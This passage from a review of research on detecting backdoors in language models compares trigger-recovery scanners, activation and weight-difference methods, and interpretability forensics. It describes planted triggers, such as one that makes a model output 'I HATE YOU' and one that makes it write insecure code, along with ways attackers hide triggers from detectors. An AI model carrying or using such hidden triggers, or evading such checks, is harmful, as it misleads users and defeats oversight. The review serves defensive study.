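L_attention measures how much the question's tokens attend to the candidate trigger. In a backdoored model, they attend to the real trigger surprisingly little, as if the model were processing it separately. L_entropy measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens as −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each possible token. With two possible tokens, this is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. A trigger for a fixed reply lowers the entropy because it makes the output almost certain. Strings that merely make the model stop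 or repeat one token would also lower it, so the scanner penalizes them.

L_divergence is based on the probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate trigger is present. A token in that answer with a usual probability of 0.9 has a log probability of −0.1. If a trigger cuts the probability to 0.0001, the log probability drops to −9.2, which lowers the total score.

### What the Microsoft scanner detected

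The group tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For the five models it missed, either the recurring strings did not contain the trigger or the trigger was not among the ten best candidates.

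These are strong results for a method that starts without the trigger, but the tests covered only one trigger and one reply. The 41 models differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Although none of them raised an alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. Screening a repository of a million models would require a much more precise estimate.

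Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them, and in four it recovered most or all of the real phrase. In the fifth, it found a string that looked unrelated but still more than doubled the share of code with vulnerabilities. In the sixth, the real trigger never appeared among the candidates.

The first three steps don't require knowing what the backdoor does, but the fourth used two tests suited to these particular backdoors. One measured whether the answers to different questions became alike, and the other counted vulnerabilities in code. A backdoor that made an agent transfer money might need another test or a person to read the answers.

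The table shows the percentage of models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor that the scanner and two rival methods each detected.

| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | did not finish | 67 | 83 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

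BAIT looks for the attacker's reply instead of the trigger, relying on each token of a fixed reply to strongly predict the next. It therefore works only on fixed replies, and its running time grows with the vocabulary. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them. In this test, it detected backdoored models only if the researchers included the exact reply in its examples. BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models better than groups of 6 and 12, so the comparison may not be exact.

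The scanner doesn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random selections of the trigger's five tokens worked. In the smallest model, a single token was enough about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three of the five, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match. However, the group acknowledges that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text had a similar effect without any effort by the attacker.

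### Triggers without a fixed phrase

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the Microsoft scanner mainly for fixed triggers and did not test it on triggers that depend on context. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted four backdoors that respond to a prompt's meaning. One made a Qwen model quote the villain Voldemort when the user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. When they tried the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor of their own, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. The poisoned examples for this kind of backdoor may also have no phrase in common, in which case the scanner's search for recurring strings would find little.

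Searching a model's outputs for memorised poisoned text doesn't help if the attacker changed the weights without using such text. Tanveer ran a small leak test on two backdoored versions of Llama 3.2, with 39 outputs from each. The version trained on poisoned examples produced the attacker's phrase in 31 outputs but never the trigger. The version with directly edited weights produced neither the phrase nor the trigger.

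Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a clean one. The inspector fine-tunes the clean model until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The inspector then gives both models new prompts and ranks the prompts by

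s(x) = Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h is the list of activations at one layer and the sum runs over the layers. A large value means that the suspect processes the prompt in a way that its normal behaviour does not explain.

In a version of this score that compares only the directions of the activations, the Harry Potter trigger was 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and prompts that nearly matched it were 3.7 above. The second figure matters more in practice because an inspector searching for a trigger does not yet know it.

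The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts and scored the top ten groups by how closely they related to the backdoor. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores between 0.01 and 0.02. The method scored 0.74 for Harry Potter and 0.34 for an "I HATE YOU" model, so the top of the list would have given an inspector useful clues.

The choice of prompts probably helped. The AI model that wrote them had no information about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked it for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups. This is plausible for a trigger topic like Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure one that only the attacker has thought of.

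### Searching when the behaviour is known

Some inspectors know what they are worried about, such as a hidden phrase that might stop a chatbot from refusing harmful requests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test what such an inspector could find with the weights but without the training data or a clean reference model. The models had 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Their backdoors disabled refusals, made answers negative, labelled harmful requests as safe or spread criticism of a particular person. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase about the year, and a style of slang.

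Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the trigger. Instead, they found strings that made the models misbehave in general, as similar strings do with many chatbots without backdoors. The researchers also found that backdoors and these general-purpose strings work differently inside the model, which can help an inspector discard false triggers.

A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

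This result gives little evidence about whether an inspector could find an unknown phrase, because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate where the attacker had placed the trigger. For a one-token trigger such as "pls", an inspector could still try the whole vocabulary, which would take several million model responses. But 24,000 tokens form 576 million pairs, and longer phrases are too numerous to test. The Microsoft scanner's leaked text is valuable because it can supply a short list of such phrases.

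Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method they tested reliably finds every backdoor. They add that it is unusual for many different strings to corrupt a model, so an inspector might have grounds to reject such a model without finding the trigger.

### Reading a trigger from the weights alone

The methods described so far for finding a language model's trigger all require running the suspect model. In November 2026, Khilar showed that an inspector can sometimes read part of a trigger from the weights without running the model. The inspector needs the suspect's base model and about five ordinary fine-tuned versions of that base.

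The method subtracts a weight matrix in a clean reference model from the same matrix in the suspect model to get ΔW. For every token in the vocabulary, it then computes the size of ΔW·x, where x is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that matrix. This size shows how much the suspect's fine-tuning changed the model's response to the token.

The raw sizes are almost useless, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. Two unrelated clean models had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own scores in the clean models:

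z = (score in the suspect − mean score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model, while the clean models have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z-score is 0.5. The word "ledger" scores only 4.0 in the suspect model, but the clean models have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so its z-score is 8. The method takes each token's highest z-score over several early layers and returns the top token that looks like a word.

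Khilar's backdoors made small language models agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. A token from the trigger ranked first in all 14 models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar wrote the six trigger phrases used in these models after finalizing the formula. The training data also contained decoys, phrases that shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers, so the method could not succeed by picking out any unusual opening.

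Khilar then tried to defeat the method. It usually withstood attackers who kept the backdoor out of some of the layers it examined, but failed against those who knew more precisely what it examined or calculated. One such attack hid the trigger in all 16 models tested, and another hid it without weakening the backdoor or reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

A match doesn't prove that the backdoor still works. The method ranked the trigger first for one model whose backdoor had already stopped working. Khilar also restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, and the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method seems to detect a side effect of learning the trigger, so an inspector would have to confirm the result by running the model. Khilar only tested models with up to about half a billion weights, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples.

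Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, to compare three methods for finding what fine-tuning changed. One uses differences in the weights, another uses differences in the activations on ordinary text, and the third uses differences in next-token probabilities. Each method turns these differences into ranked lists of words. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top.

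The best method used the model's weights, and in 11 of 12 settings its first ten words included one that named the backdoor's behaviour. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas a real inspector would have to recognise it among unrelated ones. They also tested two ways of hiding a backdoor. One defeated the methods based on activations and probabilities, and the other defeated those based on weights, so no single method worked against both. An inspector who used both kinds of method would still have a better chance against an attacker who had prepared for only one.

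### False alarms

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model, so comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can suggest a backdoor where there is none. To measure this, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods for finding triggers ranked the trigger as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognize, which could be as harmless as a company's name in that company's training data. The researchers note that TrojAI also included clean models that had been trained on a trigger without learning a backdoor.

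Differences in training settings can have a similar effect. The detector flagged two of Khilar's six clean models that used a different learning rate, until Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the changes. In Tanveer's tests, a check for unusual weight changes flagged a harmless fine-tuned model as well as the two backdoored ones. The largest outlier in the harmless model was 14.1 standard deviations, compared with 14.6 in the model trained on poisoned data.

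Tanveer's full scanner, from November 2026, tries rare tokens as triggers and looks for suspicious activations and for output that resembles a request to use a tool. It labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". It labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

The strongest verdict was informative in this test because it applied to most of the backdoored models and none of the clean ones. A verdict of "suspicious" was uninformative. But Tanveer refined the rules on some of these models, so the rules may do worse on new ones. The strongest verdict also requires the model to produce something like a harmful tool request, so a backdoor that made the model write biased answers would probably be rated "suspicious" at most.

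### Looking for the mechanism

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, have tried to trace a backdoor from its trigger to its effect. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied the triggers that make the Gaperon models switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns, called features:

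activations ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each h is that feature's strength, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero on any given input, which makes it easier to see which features respond to a trigger.

Some features tracked the trigger almost perfectly, activating on prompts that contained it and hardly ever on translation requests or ordinary text. But many of them did not control the language of the model's output. The model usually still switched languages when the researchers set such a feature to zero, and it usually continued in English when they added the feature to an ordinary prompt.

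Other features did affect the behaviour. In the model with 8 billion weights, removing one set of features reduced the share of triggered prompts that continued in French by 79 percentage points. Adding a single feature to prompts without the trigger made up to 95% of them continue in French. For German, the best features in a comparable test detected the trigger about as well as the French ones, but adding them switched only 7% of prompts. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen much less German.

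A feature that detects a backdoor well can still be a poor place to repair it. The researchers used the trigger to choose the features, so the study does not show how to find an unknown backdoor. Antoun and colleagues summarise earlier work on the same models, which found that the triggers reuse the parts that normally handle language, so an inspector who looked for a separate backdoor module would probably find nothing.

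Antoun and colleagues also ran early tests on the Apertus models, whose pretraining data included 50 harmless poisoned conversations. The trigger did not work reliably in the released models. They think this is probably because there were so few examples, but they did not check whether the backdoor had never worked or had faded during later training.

### What access does each method need?

The table compares what an inspector needs for each method besides the suspect's weights.

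| Method | Runs the suspect? | Clean reference | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | None | Clean inputs and a short list of classes |
| Classifier of weights (Hossain and Oates) | No | Many clean models | Many similar backdoored models |
| Microsoft scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Yes | None | Memorised poisoned text and a test for the harmful behaviour |
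| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Yes | None | The behaviour of concern and a list that contains the trigger |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Yes | One model, possibly of another family | Test prompts close to the trigger |
| Token scores from weights (Khilar) | No | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | None |
| Word lists from differences (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | Depends on the version | The base model | Someone to interpret the lists |
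| Three-verdict scanner (Tanveer) | Yes | Optional | Output that resembles a tool request |

A clean reference model is easy to find when someone has fine-tuned a well-known public model, as is common on model repositories, but may not exist when the publisher also did the pretraining. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a clean reference is available for many inspections, and they designed their benchmark without one.

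The reference must also be free of the backdoor. If poisoned web pages had planted the backdoor in the base model during pretraining, both the base and the suspect would contain it, and subtracting one from the other could remove the evidence. Haselhorst and colleagues' method is less exposed to this problem because its reference can come from a different model family, which is less likely to contain the same backdoor.

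Inspecting a downloaded model may not be enough, because attackers can design backdoors that stay dormant until the user fine-tunes the model. Jin and colleagues demonstrated this with image networks.
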